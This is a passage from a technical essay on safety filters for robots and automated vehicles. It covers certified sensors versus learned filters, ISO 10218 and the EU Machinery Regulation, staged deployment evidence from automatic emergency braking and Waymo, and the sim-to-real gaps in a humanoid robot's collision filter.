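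German occupational-safety bodies have objected to relying on arguments of this kind. KAN (2021), which represents them in standardisation, pointed out that safety would then depend mainly on following a process and not on verifiable properties of the product. Someone would also first have to show that the criteria for a good argument are complete and reliable.

This criticism is fair, since a well-organised safety case can still rest on unrepresentative images. But there is no simple property to verify instead. DGUV acknowledges that nobody can fully specify the environment of a system that detects people, because people look so different. It asks manufacturers to identify rare cases in advance and keep reviewing the system's behaviour in the field.

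The safety-equipment maker Pilz predicted in an interview with Computer&AUTOMATION that AI-based detection and tracking would become a basic part of protecting people in factories.

### Two channels, worked through

Suppose a learned filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous approaches and a scanner misses 1 in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same approach in 1 of every 1,000,000 cases (0.01 × 0.0001).

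Now suppose that 1% of the filter's misses also defeat the scanner. Both then fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of approaches, 100 times as many as if their failures were independent. Because this equals the scanner's total miss rate, the filter also misses every approach that the scanner misses, so it prevents none of the collisions that the scanner alone would have allowed.

With ten dangerous approaches an hour, the figures are:

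| Protection | Share of approaches missed | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 10⁻² | 10 hours |
| Scanner alone | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 hours |
| Both, with independent misses | 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 hours |
| Both, when 1% of the filter's misses defeat the scanner | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 hours |

Even in the last case, the filter handles 99% of approaches before the scanner has to stop the robot. This could make the robot much more productive, but it doesn't make the filter an extra layer of protection.

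Some conditions could affect both the camera-based filter and the scanner. A person in black clothing in a dim corridor may be hard for the camera to see and reflect little of the scanner's light. A trolley can block the view of both sensors if they are mounted at the same height. On an oily floor like the one in the tests by Lin and colleagues, both systems might detect an obstacle in time and the robot could still slide into it, because both rely on the robot's grip on the floor to stop it.

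The scanner's miss rate in ordinary tests can also be misleading. Once a filter handles most approaches, the scanner mainly has to detect those the filter missed, which may be unusually difficult. The filter can also create new situations, for instance by backing the robot towards a side the scanner doesn't cover. Engineers should therefore recreate the filter's known misses in front of the scanner rather than just multiply two miss rates from separate tests.

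### Robot standards in December 2026

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. The 2011 edition of the part on robots required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The older edition demanded level d for safety-related controls in general. As IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, the new one gives a default level for each function:

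| Safety function | Default level |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop, triggered by a protective device | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Speed limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a more extensive risk assessment. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* says that one way to meet the stricter requirement is SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 260 years of continuous use.

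The standard also allows contact between a person and a robot if the pressure and force stay below set limits. A robot that is light and slow enough can therefore be safe without detecting people. For very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, the usual requirement falls to level b.

But the new edition doesn't cover many of the robots for which researchers are developing learned filters. The scope published by ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots, household products and service robots in places open to the public, such as a delivery robot in a public library. ISO 13482 is the standard for service robots, and its new edition was in the final stage of approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

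Standards for humanoids are further behind. The same article reports on a review of five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published. ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, was the most likely to cover a humanoid walking around a factory, but it had no publication date. China's 2026 standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI includes safety and ethics, but it is a framework for organising future standards and does not provide a test for safety filters.

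Manufacturers are already selling these robots. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a forecast of more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026. It also notes that switching a humanoid off in an emergency is complicated because the robot needs active control to stay standing.

Humanoids pose a serious problem for independent protection. When a scanner detects a person and cuts the power, brakes can hold a wheeled robot still, but a humanoid may fall on that person. The humanoid could crouch or step back instead, but the controller that keeps it balanced would then be part of the safety function and would need the same reliability. On many humanoids, including the one Li used, the ordinary walking controller also balances the robot, so the protection would depend on the system it is supposed to supervise.

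### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. It exempts machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so a team can test such a robot without meeting its requirements. A company that sells the robot to a warehouse can't rely on that exemption.

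The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. If a manufacturer's risk assessment relies on a learned filter to prevent injuries, the filter meets this definition even if the manufacturer calls it an "assistant".

The strictest assessment rules cover safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether they are sold separately as safety components or built into a machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that these products need third-party assessment. Conventional devices that detect people are in a less strict category, where manufacturers can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Following harmonised standards creates a legal presumption that a product complies.

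It is still unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale, as most of the filters in this field do. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks it can, because the system's behaviour comes from learning even if its parameters no longer change. The phrase could equally mean only systems that keep changing in use.

The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation should help, although it won't be legally binding and its chapter on AI safety functions isn't out. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released four other chapters by November 2026, but the editorial group had not fully approved the AI draft. A manufacturer planning to sell a filter as a safety function in 2027 would be wise to assume that the filter needs a third-party assessment.

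The Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to allow it to be corrected at all times. They must record data on safety-related decisions made by software, and manufacturers must keep this data for a year. The machine must not change its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if this could create a hazard. A filter that updates itself after every shift would therefore be hard to justify.

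In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) names autonomous anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans among the products affected. It cautions that the effect of the change will depend on how the Commission writes the new requirements.

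Manufacturers therefore have legal duties but few technical standards showing how a learned filter can meet them. ISO 10218 became a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but under the old Directive, which will apply for only a few more weeks.

### What a sensor's certificate covers

A safety laser scanner typically has a certificate for Performance Level d or SIL 2. The certificate covers the scanner's ability to detect test objects of a stated size, including very dark ones, within a stated range and response time. The scanner must also signal a stop if it develops an internal fault or its window becomes too dirty.

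A safety scanner's certificate doesn't establish that the robot won't hit people. Most safety scanners monitor a single flat plane, so one mounted near the floor can detect a person's legs but miss someone leaning over a table. The robot's manufacturer still has to choose the right detection zone, mount the scanner properly and make sure the brakes work. The certificate usually covers only the stop signal, not the distance readings the scanner sends to a navigation system. A learned filter that uses those readings doesn't inherit the scanner's rating.

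Three-dimensional sensors reduce the problem of sensing only a single plane. SICK's safeVisionary2, a depth camera, is certified to level c. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports that Sonair's device became the first certified 3D ultrasonic safety sensor in June 2026. Ultrasound complements a camera because darkness and glass don't affect it in the same way. It can have other weaknesses, such as difficulty detecting soft materials that absorb sound, so the two still need testing together.

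### A filter that engineers can inspect

Certified sensors help little when a robot must touch one object and avoid another beside it. In November 2026, Liu, Hou and colleagues built a filter for such a task (*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*). An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid, which uses a rigid tool to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches.

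Before each session, the robot stands still while its head camera records colour and depth images. The team marks the cabinets, handles and nearby wall areas in the image, and software fits flat surfaces to the marked areas and turns those surfaces into boxes. The cabinet boxes have a fixed size, chosen as an upper limit, and extend 2 cm in front of the fitted surface to leave room for the handle. The operator then chooses a target switch, and the software removes that switch's box.

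A CBF program keeps the tool at least 5 cm from the three remaining boxes (the other switch and two areas of wall). If the operator keeps pushing towards a box when the tool is at that limit, the arm returns to its starting position and waits for an explicit command to resume.

The filter has no learned policy or latent state, so an engineer can check its constraints by comparing three boxes with the real wall. In each of 12 rounds on the robot, the operator deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong switch. The tool never operated or accidentally touched that switch, and the arm returned automatically in 11 rounds. The operator successfully used the target switch in 10 rounds. In the other two, the operator had changed the target to a switch that the tool couldn't properly reach from where the robot stood.

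The smallest measured gap was 49.04 mm, slightly under the 50 mm limit, probably because the arm lagged behind its commands. But this is the distance to a box in the model, so it wouldn't show whether that box was in the wrong place. The real-robot tests also included no runs without the filter for comparison.

The trials exposed two design errors. In one round, the tool moved past the edge of a box into a position that the geometry calculation couldn't handle, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator requested a manual return. At one candidate standing position, the arm's "safe" return pose was only 4.92 cm from the wrong switch, so the team added a check for this. An hourly hardware failure rate would not include either error. Because the filter could be inspected, Liu and colleagues were able to trace both errors to specific pieces of geometry. They also reproduced the freeze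 from recorded arm positions.

A rule can be easy to inspect and still be incomplete. The hardware filter removes all protection around the target, so any part of the robot may touch it. In simulated tests of a similar rule, a middle finger pressed against the guard around a button with 8 to 9 N of force. A stricter version allowed only the index fingertip to touch the button and limited how it could move. All nine runs with that version were safe, compared with five of nine without a filter.

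A machinery-safety engineer still wouldn't accept this filter as the last layer of protection. It depends on one camera, and its boxes don't change once the session starts, so it can't react to a colleague who steps up to the panel. Its control loop is meant to run every 20 ms but took longer on 461 occasions. The switches carried no electricity, and the team states that the study provides no evidence for live work.

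### Spills and other hazards that distance can't reveal

The main objection to relying on certified sensors is that they can't detect many of the hazards that learned filters were invented for. A scanner can measure the distance to an open bag of sweets but can't detect that the bag is about to tip. It would respond the same way whether the robot was holding a sponge or a kitchen knife.

Protecting people often doesn't require recognising the hazard. Under the European Union's Regulation, manufacturers must eliminate hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and then warn users about the remaining risks. A robot that carries hot soup could use a container with a locking lid. If that isn't possible, a scanner could keep the robot away from people while it carries soup. Neither measure involves predicting a spill. A learned filter can be the only safeguard against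 spilling sweets, because spilt sweets harm no one.

This argument is convincing for a factory or a hospital kitchen, where people can stay out of the way. It is much weaker for a robot that hands a cup of tea to someone in bed. The robot has to come close, and the person may prefer a cup without a lid. The harm then depends on how the tea moves, so a force limit protects the person from a hard push but not from a scald.

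A manufacturer could have the robot serve lukewarm tea or leave the task to a human carer, and for now that may be the sensible choice. If the robot is to serve hot tea and rely on a learned filter to recognise when a spill is likely, the filter becomes a safety function. A certified scanner elsewhere on the robot does not show that the filter will recognise a tilting cup in time.

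## The case for evidence from operation

A filter that fails once in 10,000 servings of tea will probably pass every test a laboratory has time to run. If 500 robots each serve 20 cups a day, it will fail about once a day. On this view, some failures are so rare that they appear only in use, so a developer should introduce the filter gradually, measure what happens, and give the robot more freedom only when the results justify it.

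### Widening use in stages

Collecting evidence from operation usually starts with silent running, which self-driving car developers call shadow mode. The filter receives live sensor data and records what it would have done, but can't change any commands.

Suppose 50 robots run like this for eight hours a day over 30 days, 12,000 robot-hours in all, and the filter would have overridden 600 commands. Reviewers watch the recordings and judge that 540 of those commands were safe. The filter would therefore have intervened falsely about once every 22 robot-hours, but none of these interventions actually interrupted a robot. Reviewers can also look for hazards that the filter failed to flag.

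But the robots never carried out the filter's corrections, so the recordings contain none of the closed-loop distribution shift that begins when the filter is switched on. Later stages have gaps of their own:

| Stage | What the filter controls | What developers can measure | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing | Overrides it would have made, hazards it didn't flag | Whether its corrections work |
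| Supervised use | The robot, with a person ready to stop it | Corrections, and stops by the supervisor | Whether the filter would have acted in time without the supervisor |
| Restricted areas | The robot at chosen sites or low speeds | Collisions, near misses and blocked tasks | How it performs elsewhere |
| General use | The robot wherever customers take it | Failure rates across many sites | Harm that nobody reports |

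Developers should decide in advance which results would move the robot forward a stage and which would send it back, because otherwise they will be tempted to explain away poor results in any given week.

### How a car decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the closest widely deployed example of a perception-based filter. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, AEB uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, then brakes for the driver or adds to the driver's braking. The driver is the nominal policy and automatic braking is the fallback. Nearly all new US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) now have AEB, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

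A typical system uses a camera, often with radar. A detector, usually a trained network, picks out vehicles and pedestrians, and software tracks how far away each one is and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing distance by closing speed gives the time to collision. For a stationary obstacle, a car that travels at speed *v*, brakes at *b* and takes τ seconds to respond must start braking when the time to collision is no less than

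τ + v/2b.

At 20 m/s (45 mph), with braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, the system must trigger the brakes at least 1.45 s before the car would reach the obstacle. A driver could still swerve after that point, because moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s at any speed. Between 1.45 s and 0.9 s before impact, the system therefore can't distinguish a driver who hasn't noticed the obstacle from one who is about to steer around it.

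At 40 m/s (90 mph), braking must start 2.7 s ahead, while the swerve still takes 0.9 s. The gap between the two, when the system cannot know whether the driver will swerve, grows from about half a second to almost two seconds. A system that prevents every high-speed crash will therefore often brake for drivers who were about to change lanes.

Designers can let the car brake later and accept a slower collision. If the car at 20 m/s starts its response at 0.9 s, it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, with less than half its original kinetic energy. The collision counts as a failure on a test track, but the reduction in speed could easily save someone's life.

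### Track tests and unexpected braking

NHTSA's 2024 rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also brake automatically at higher speeds, even if they can't prevent the crash. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the upper limits for automatic braking as 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark.

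The rule has two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. These tests are sensible, but ordinary roads contain far more than two kinds of harmless object.

Driver complaints can reveal problems with systems already in use. In February 2022, after hundreds of complaints, NHTSA opened investigations into unexpected braking in about 1.7 million Hondas and 416,000 Teslas. The Honda investigation concerned automatic emergency braking, while the Tesla investigation concerned braking while driver assistance was on. NHTSA widened the Honda investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles in 2024. Complaints are a poor way to estimate how often a problem occurs, because many drivers never complain and some misjudge why the car braked.

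The automatic emergency braking rule isn't in force yet. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers to 2032. The proposal is open for public comment. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asks for data on false braking and its dangers. A road-safety campaign group quoted by Perez called the delay unnecessary.

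### What 98 million vehicles show

The best evidence on AEB comes from PARTS, a research partnership between carmakers and the US government. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The combined data included 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes, 2.1 million of them in the kinds of crashes that the driver assistance features should prevent.

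Researchers usually don't know how far each car has driven, so they can't compare crashes per mile. The study instead used quasi-induced exposure, which compares the number of relevant crashes with the number of control crashes, a type the feature shouldn't affect. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 control crashes, while cars with AEB do so 51 times. The estimated reduction is 49%, however far either group drove.

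That is roughly what PARTS found:

| Feature | Reduction in relevant crashes | Reduction where someone had a moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| AEB, hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian AEB, hitting someone outside a vehicle | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane-departure warning with lane-keeping assistance, leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |

AEB reduces injuries more than it reduces crashes, probably in part because late braking can soften a crash without preventing it. Warnings alone did not significantly reduce the number of cars leaving the road, which suggests that filter designers can't assume an alarm will substitute for an intervention.

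The method may be biased because studies of this type often use being hit from behind as the control crash, and false braking can cause such crashes. That would inflate the control count and make AEB look more effective than it is. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a check using mileage and telematics data (driving data sent by the cars). The check showed a 50% reduction, against 48% from the crash-based method, so the bias is probably small. Neither method counts false braking that ends without a crash.

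The result for pedestrians is less encouraging, and it matters more for robots that work around people. A system can brake for a dummy on a track and still prevent only about one in twelve pedestrian crashes on the road. Poor performance in the dark may be part of the reason. Some drivers may also have switched the feature off, which the study's data couldn't show.

Even with 98 million vehicles, the estimated 10% reduction in fatal and serious pedestrian crashes was not statistically significant. A company with 1,000 delivery robots can't expect to establish in its first year of operation how well its filter prevents serious injuries.

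### More caught, more false alarms

Making automatic emergency braking (AEB) more sensitive prevents more crashes but also causes more false braking, which can outnumber real emergencies even when the system rarely misjudges an object. Suppose a car meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles and passes ten harmless objects per mile that slightly resemble a hazard. It then passes a million such objects for every emergency. If the system brakes for one in 100,000 of them, it brakes falsely ten times per emergency.

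Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 95% of emergencies instead of 90%, but doubles the false braking. For every 20 emergencies, it catches one more and brakes falsely another 200 times. Those extra false brakings are a nuisance on an empty road, but one of them could kill someone if a lorry is close behind.

The balance between justified and unnecessary overrides depends heavily on the nominal policy. Human drivers rarely need correcting, so even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the times it overrides them. The policies that Yoo and colleagues tested collided in nearly half of their unfiltered simulated runs, so many more overrides would be justified. The same filter may therefore become a nuisance when a team improves its nominal policy.

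The US Air Force faced this problem with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on F-16 fighters since 2014. The designers' requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid hitting the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. It takes over only when it is almost too late to avoid the ground by rolling to wings-level and pulling up hard. An alert pilot would normally have acted by then.

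Because the system ranks the pilot's freedom above collision avoidance, it won't prevent every crash. But pilots who trust it not to interfere are more likely to leave it on, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. It is a good precedent for a filter that overrides a skilled human. However, it has no learned perception, so its record isn't evidence that a camera would recognise a hillside in fog.

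### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has much the largest published record of a machine with learned perception driving among the public. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Its comparison with human drivers gives these crash rates:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
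|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

The human benchmark matters as much as Waymo's own numbers. It uses police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles.

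Waymo also weights the human driving data towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. The resulting injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either city.

The most debatable step is the correction for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. The conclusion doesn't depend on the correction, because the airbag comparison doesn't use it and still shows an 82% reduction.

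The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than an attentive driver would be. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. The result is smaller but also favors Waymo. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than the average driver on the streets they use.

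Waymo's figures are much weaker evidence for a safety filter than for the driving system as a whole, which includes the planner, the operating limits and remote staff who can give the car information in ambiguous situations. The figures don't show how often one component corrected a dangerous command from another, or how many crashes would have happened without those corrections. Studies of automatic emergency braking (AEB) come closer to measuring this, because they compare cars with and without the filter.

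### The freeway restriction

The 82% figure does not cover freeways, where Waymo had problems in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that by June, Waymo's cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, and that the company recalled more than 3,800 vehicles.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes both incidents and reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in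 May.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November and a recall of all 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Testing there continues with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), so freeway driving is in effect supervised again.

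Waymo says none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. But a car in a closed lane can kill a road worker, and a table of crashes would not show that danger, just as the collision count did not show the negative barrier values in the robot tests by Derajić and colleagues. Developers therefore also need to record late overrides, very small clearances and entries into forbidden areas.

It is fair to see the restriction either as a failure of staged deployment, since the cars reached freeways before they could handle closures reliably, or as the system working, since a regulator acted before anyone was hurt. But the lack of injuries was partly luck, and a developer can't count on the same outcome again.

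### People who never agreed to be test subjects

One objection is that the early stages expose people to a risk nobody has measured yet, including road workers who, unlike robotaxi passengers, did not choose to take it.

Waymo argues against waiting for perfect technology by citing a model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the model, deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong for cars because 40,901 people died on United States roads in 2023, according to PARTS.

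The argument against waiting applies only if the machine is already at least a little safer than what it replaces, which the early stages are supposed to establish. It is also much weaker for most robots. A delivery robot in a library replaces a person pushing a trolley, which hardly ever injures anyone, so waiting another year does little harm.

Developers can collect much of the evidence without putting people at serious risk. Running the filter silently, without letting it control the robot, adds no danger if the robot already has adequate protection. Later, the filter can act while a certified scanner remains in place. If the scanner has to stop the robot for a person, the filter has probably acted too late or not at all, and the developer learns of the miss without an injury. For hazards that a scanner can't detect, the robot can work with harmless substitutes. For example, it could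 serve lukewarm tea for a year, and the spills would reveal the filter's misses without scalding anyone.

A human supervisor is less dependable than either of these. If a robot needs help once a week, the person watching it will probably have stopped paying attention by the time it does. Supervised use is safest when the robot moves slowly enough for a distracted person to react.

None of this removes all the risk. Before deploying a release, Waymo uses tests and a safety case, rather than its road record, to decide whether the release is safe enough. It then uses evidence from operation to check whether that decision was right. This order seems right for robots too.

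### When the software changes

A long operating record applies only to the software version that produced it. Retraining a network to fix one fault can also change how it responds in unrelated situations, so a million hours of good operation before an update may not count as evidence for the updated filter.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions. The company argues that its mileage has grown so quickly that recent versions account for a large share of the total, and that dividing the data would leave too little for firm conclusions. It also points out that studies of automatic emergency braking pool data from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but it doesn't establish that the latest version is as safe as last year's average. Waymo relies on separate checks of each release for that.

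The record does provide some evidence about the developer. A company whose last 20 updates were all safe has probably learned how to test them. In the PARTS study, the effectiveness of AEB rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations, so changes are often improvements. Updates can also correct a fault across a whole fleet at once. One of Waymo's two November recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Rivers reports that the company had fixed this in software before it filed the recall. But the earlier corrections for construction zones didn't work.

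Developers can recover part of the evidence from the old filter's operation by running the new filter on stored sensor data and comparing the two filters' decisions. If the decisions differ at 300 moments in 12,000 hours, people can review all 300. They should also check whether the new filter repeats the old one's known misses, since these would not show up as differences.

Replay, like silent running, can't show where the new filter's own corrections would take the robot. A small change to a threshold might need only a few days of supervised use before the robot returns to normal service. After a new camera is installed or the world model is retrained, the robot should go back to the early stages for much longer, even if the old version never hurt anyone.

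## Do simulated results predict results on the robot?

A team that retrains its filter every month can't repeat months of supervised use each time, so it will rely heavily on simulation. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the team wants to predict. Suppose the robot collides in 10% of simulated runs with filter A and in 20% with filter B. Tests on the real robot could then turn out in three ways:

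| Outcome | Filter A on the robot | Filter B on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The rates match | 10% | 20% |
| Only the ranking matches | 30% | 45% |
| Neither matches | 30% | 25% |

If only the ranking matches, a team can still use simulation to choose between A and B, but not to decide whether A can work near people, because that decision depends on the 30%.

Supporters of simulation often claim only that it ranks policies correctly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) argues that a simulator with slightly inflated scores is still useful, because a policy that does much better in it will probably do better in reality too. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn simulated improvements into real ones. The accuracy of simulation can also vary within one experiment. The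 filtered robot of Yoo and colleagues hit people about as often as simulation predicted, but it hit fixed obstacles three times as often as predicted.

### A humanoid with a camera, a lidar or both

Li trained three versions of the humanoid's filter in simulation, one using the camera, one using the lidar and one using both. Li then tested them on the Unitree G1, fine-tuned them on 157 trajectories recorded by remote control, and tested them again. These are the shares of runs with a collision:

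| Filter | Simulation | Robot, before fine-tuning | Robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Lidar | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Camera and lidar | 18% | 20% | 10% |

The three filters ranked the same in simulation as on the robot, apart from a tie after fine-tuning. The simulated collision rate was far off for the camera filter and fairly close for the other two. Li concludes that the lidar filter has the smaller sim-to-real gap.

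A plausible reason is that the colour of a pixel depends on the lighting, the lens and the paint, while a lidar reading depends mainly on distance. A bin 1 m away therefore produces similar lidar points in the simulator and in the laboratory, but may produce quite different camera images.

Li also made the real scans look more like the simulated ones, which showed only the obstacles and not the laboratory around them. To do this, Li removed points from the floor, the robot's own body and anything more than 6 m away. Removing the background from a photograph is not as simple.

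During fine-tuning, Li retrained only the networks that score and choose commands, leaving unchanged those that turn images and scans into features. Collisions with the camera filter still fell from eight to five, so the features from real images must have contained useful information that the filter had not learned to use from rendered images.

But cameras don't always transfer this badly. Li rendered the laboratory with Gaussian splatting, and Yoo and colleagues used the same technique for a camera-only filter that lost much less performance on the real robot. Appearance may not be the only cause of Li's drop. The simulated G1 provides 37 joint positions and the real one provides 29, so Li had to pad the real readings to fit the network.

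### The real test was harder

The unfiltered robot collided in about half of the simulated runs but in every real one. In simulation, Li chose random start and goal positions in a 7 m by 6 m area and placed bins near the path. Of these runs, 10% had no bin, 45% had one and 45% had two. On the robot, all ten layouts had a single blue bin, placed where the unfiltered robot was expected to hit it.

About half of the simulated runs therefore needed no filter, which makes every filter's collision rate look lower. If the filters never caused a collision in a run that would otherwise have been safe, the camera filter's collisions, which occurred in 30% of all runs, were all among the 49% that needed a filter. On that assumption, it failed in roughly 61% (30/49) of the runs that needed one.

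| Filter | Simulation, only runs that needed help | Robot, before fine-tuning | Robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 61% | 80% | 50% |
| Lidar | 41% | 30% | 10% |
| Camera and lidar | 37% | 20% | 10% |

The camera filter's gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 19. A filter that fails in 61% of runs has about an 18% probability of colliding in at least eight of ten, so chance could explain the remaining gap. The two filters with lidar did better on the robot than in simulation, even before fine-tuning.

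This correction is only approximate. If the camera filter caused some collisions itself, its corrected rate would be below 61% and the gap would be larger. The simulated figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the unfiltered success and collision rates add up to 104% even though Li counts a run as successful only if it has no collision.

The filtered robot also moved more slowly in the laboratory, averaging between 0.2 and 0.26 m/s, compared with about 0.4 m/s in simulation. The laboratory layouts were harder, but the lower speed gave the robot more time to react.

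None of this explains why the camera filter collided more often than the lidar filter on the robot. Both faced the same ten layouts, and before fine-tuning the camera filter collided in eight and the lidar filter in three. The larger problem is that every layout used the same kind of bin. Lidar easily detects a solid, opaque bin, but the camera filter might do better with a glass door. The bins were also blue both in simulation and in the real tests, so the results don't show whether the camera filter would avoid a grey one. Li plans to add geometric features to help the camera filter handle other types of obstacle.

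Ten runs are also too few to check the ranking of filters with similar collision rates. Li built a second version of each filter with a world model. For the lidar filter, adding the world model raised the collision rate in simulation from 20% to 23%. On the robot, before fine-tuning, it lowered the number of collisions from three to two, so a single run reversed the ranking.

### Timing belongs in the comparison

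A simulator can pause simulated time while a network computes, so a filter that takes one second per decision can look as good as one that takes ten milliseconds. The collision rate from such a simulator leaves out any collisions that computation delay would cause on the robot.

Li's filter runs on an external computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4080 graphics card, but the sensors limit how often it gets new data. A new image arrives every 67 ms and a new lidar scan about every 143 ms. Because the filter averages its features over ten frames, its information is on average 4.5 frames older than the newest frame. That is 0.30 s for the camera and, if each frame is a separate scan, 0.64 s for the lidar.

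At 0.25 m/s, the robot covers 8 cm in 0.30 s and 16 cm in 0.64 s, which hardly matters in front of a stationary bin. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 48 cm and 102 cm in those times. Li averaged the features in simulation too, so the filter could learn to allow for this delay around stationary bins. Neither the simulation nor the laboratory tests show whether the delay is acceptable around people.

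#### Late, missing and interrupted data

A designer can allow for a fixed delay by widening the margin, as in the stopping example. Occasional long delays are more dangerous. Suppose 99 out of 100 decisions take 50 ms and one takes 500 ms. The average is only 54.5 ms, but at 15 decisions a second, a slow one occurs about every seven seconds. If a person and a robot are approaching each other at a combined 1.85 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.93 m during each slow decision.

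Dropped frames can also distort a filter's estimate of motion. Yoo and colleagues' filter estimates a person's movement from three successive images. If the software replaces a missing image with a copy of the previous one, a walking person seems to stand still, and the filter may intervene too late. If the software skips the missing image without recording the lost time, the person seems to move twice as fast, and the filter may intervene unnecessarily.

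A robot whose filter runs on an external computer also needs a rule for what to do if the connection drops. If it keeps following the nominal policy, its commands are unfiltered, and if it repeats the last approved command, it keeps walking in a direction that may no longer be safe. Stopping is probably best for the G1 in an open room, because its walking controller runs on board and can keep it balanced. The timer that triggers the stop must also run on board, since the external computer can't send a stop command over a broken connection.

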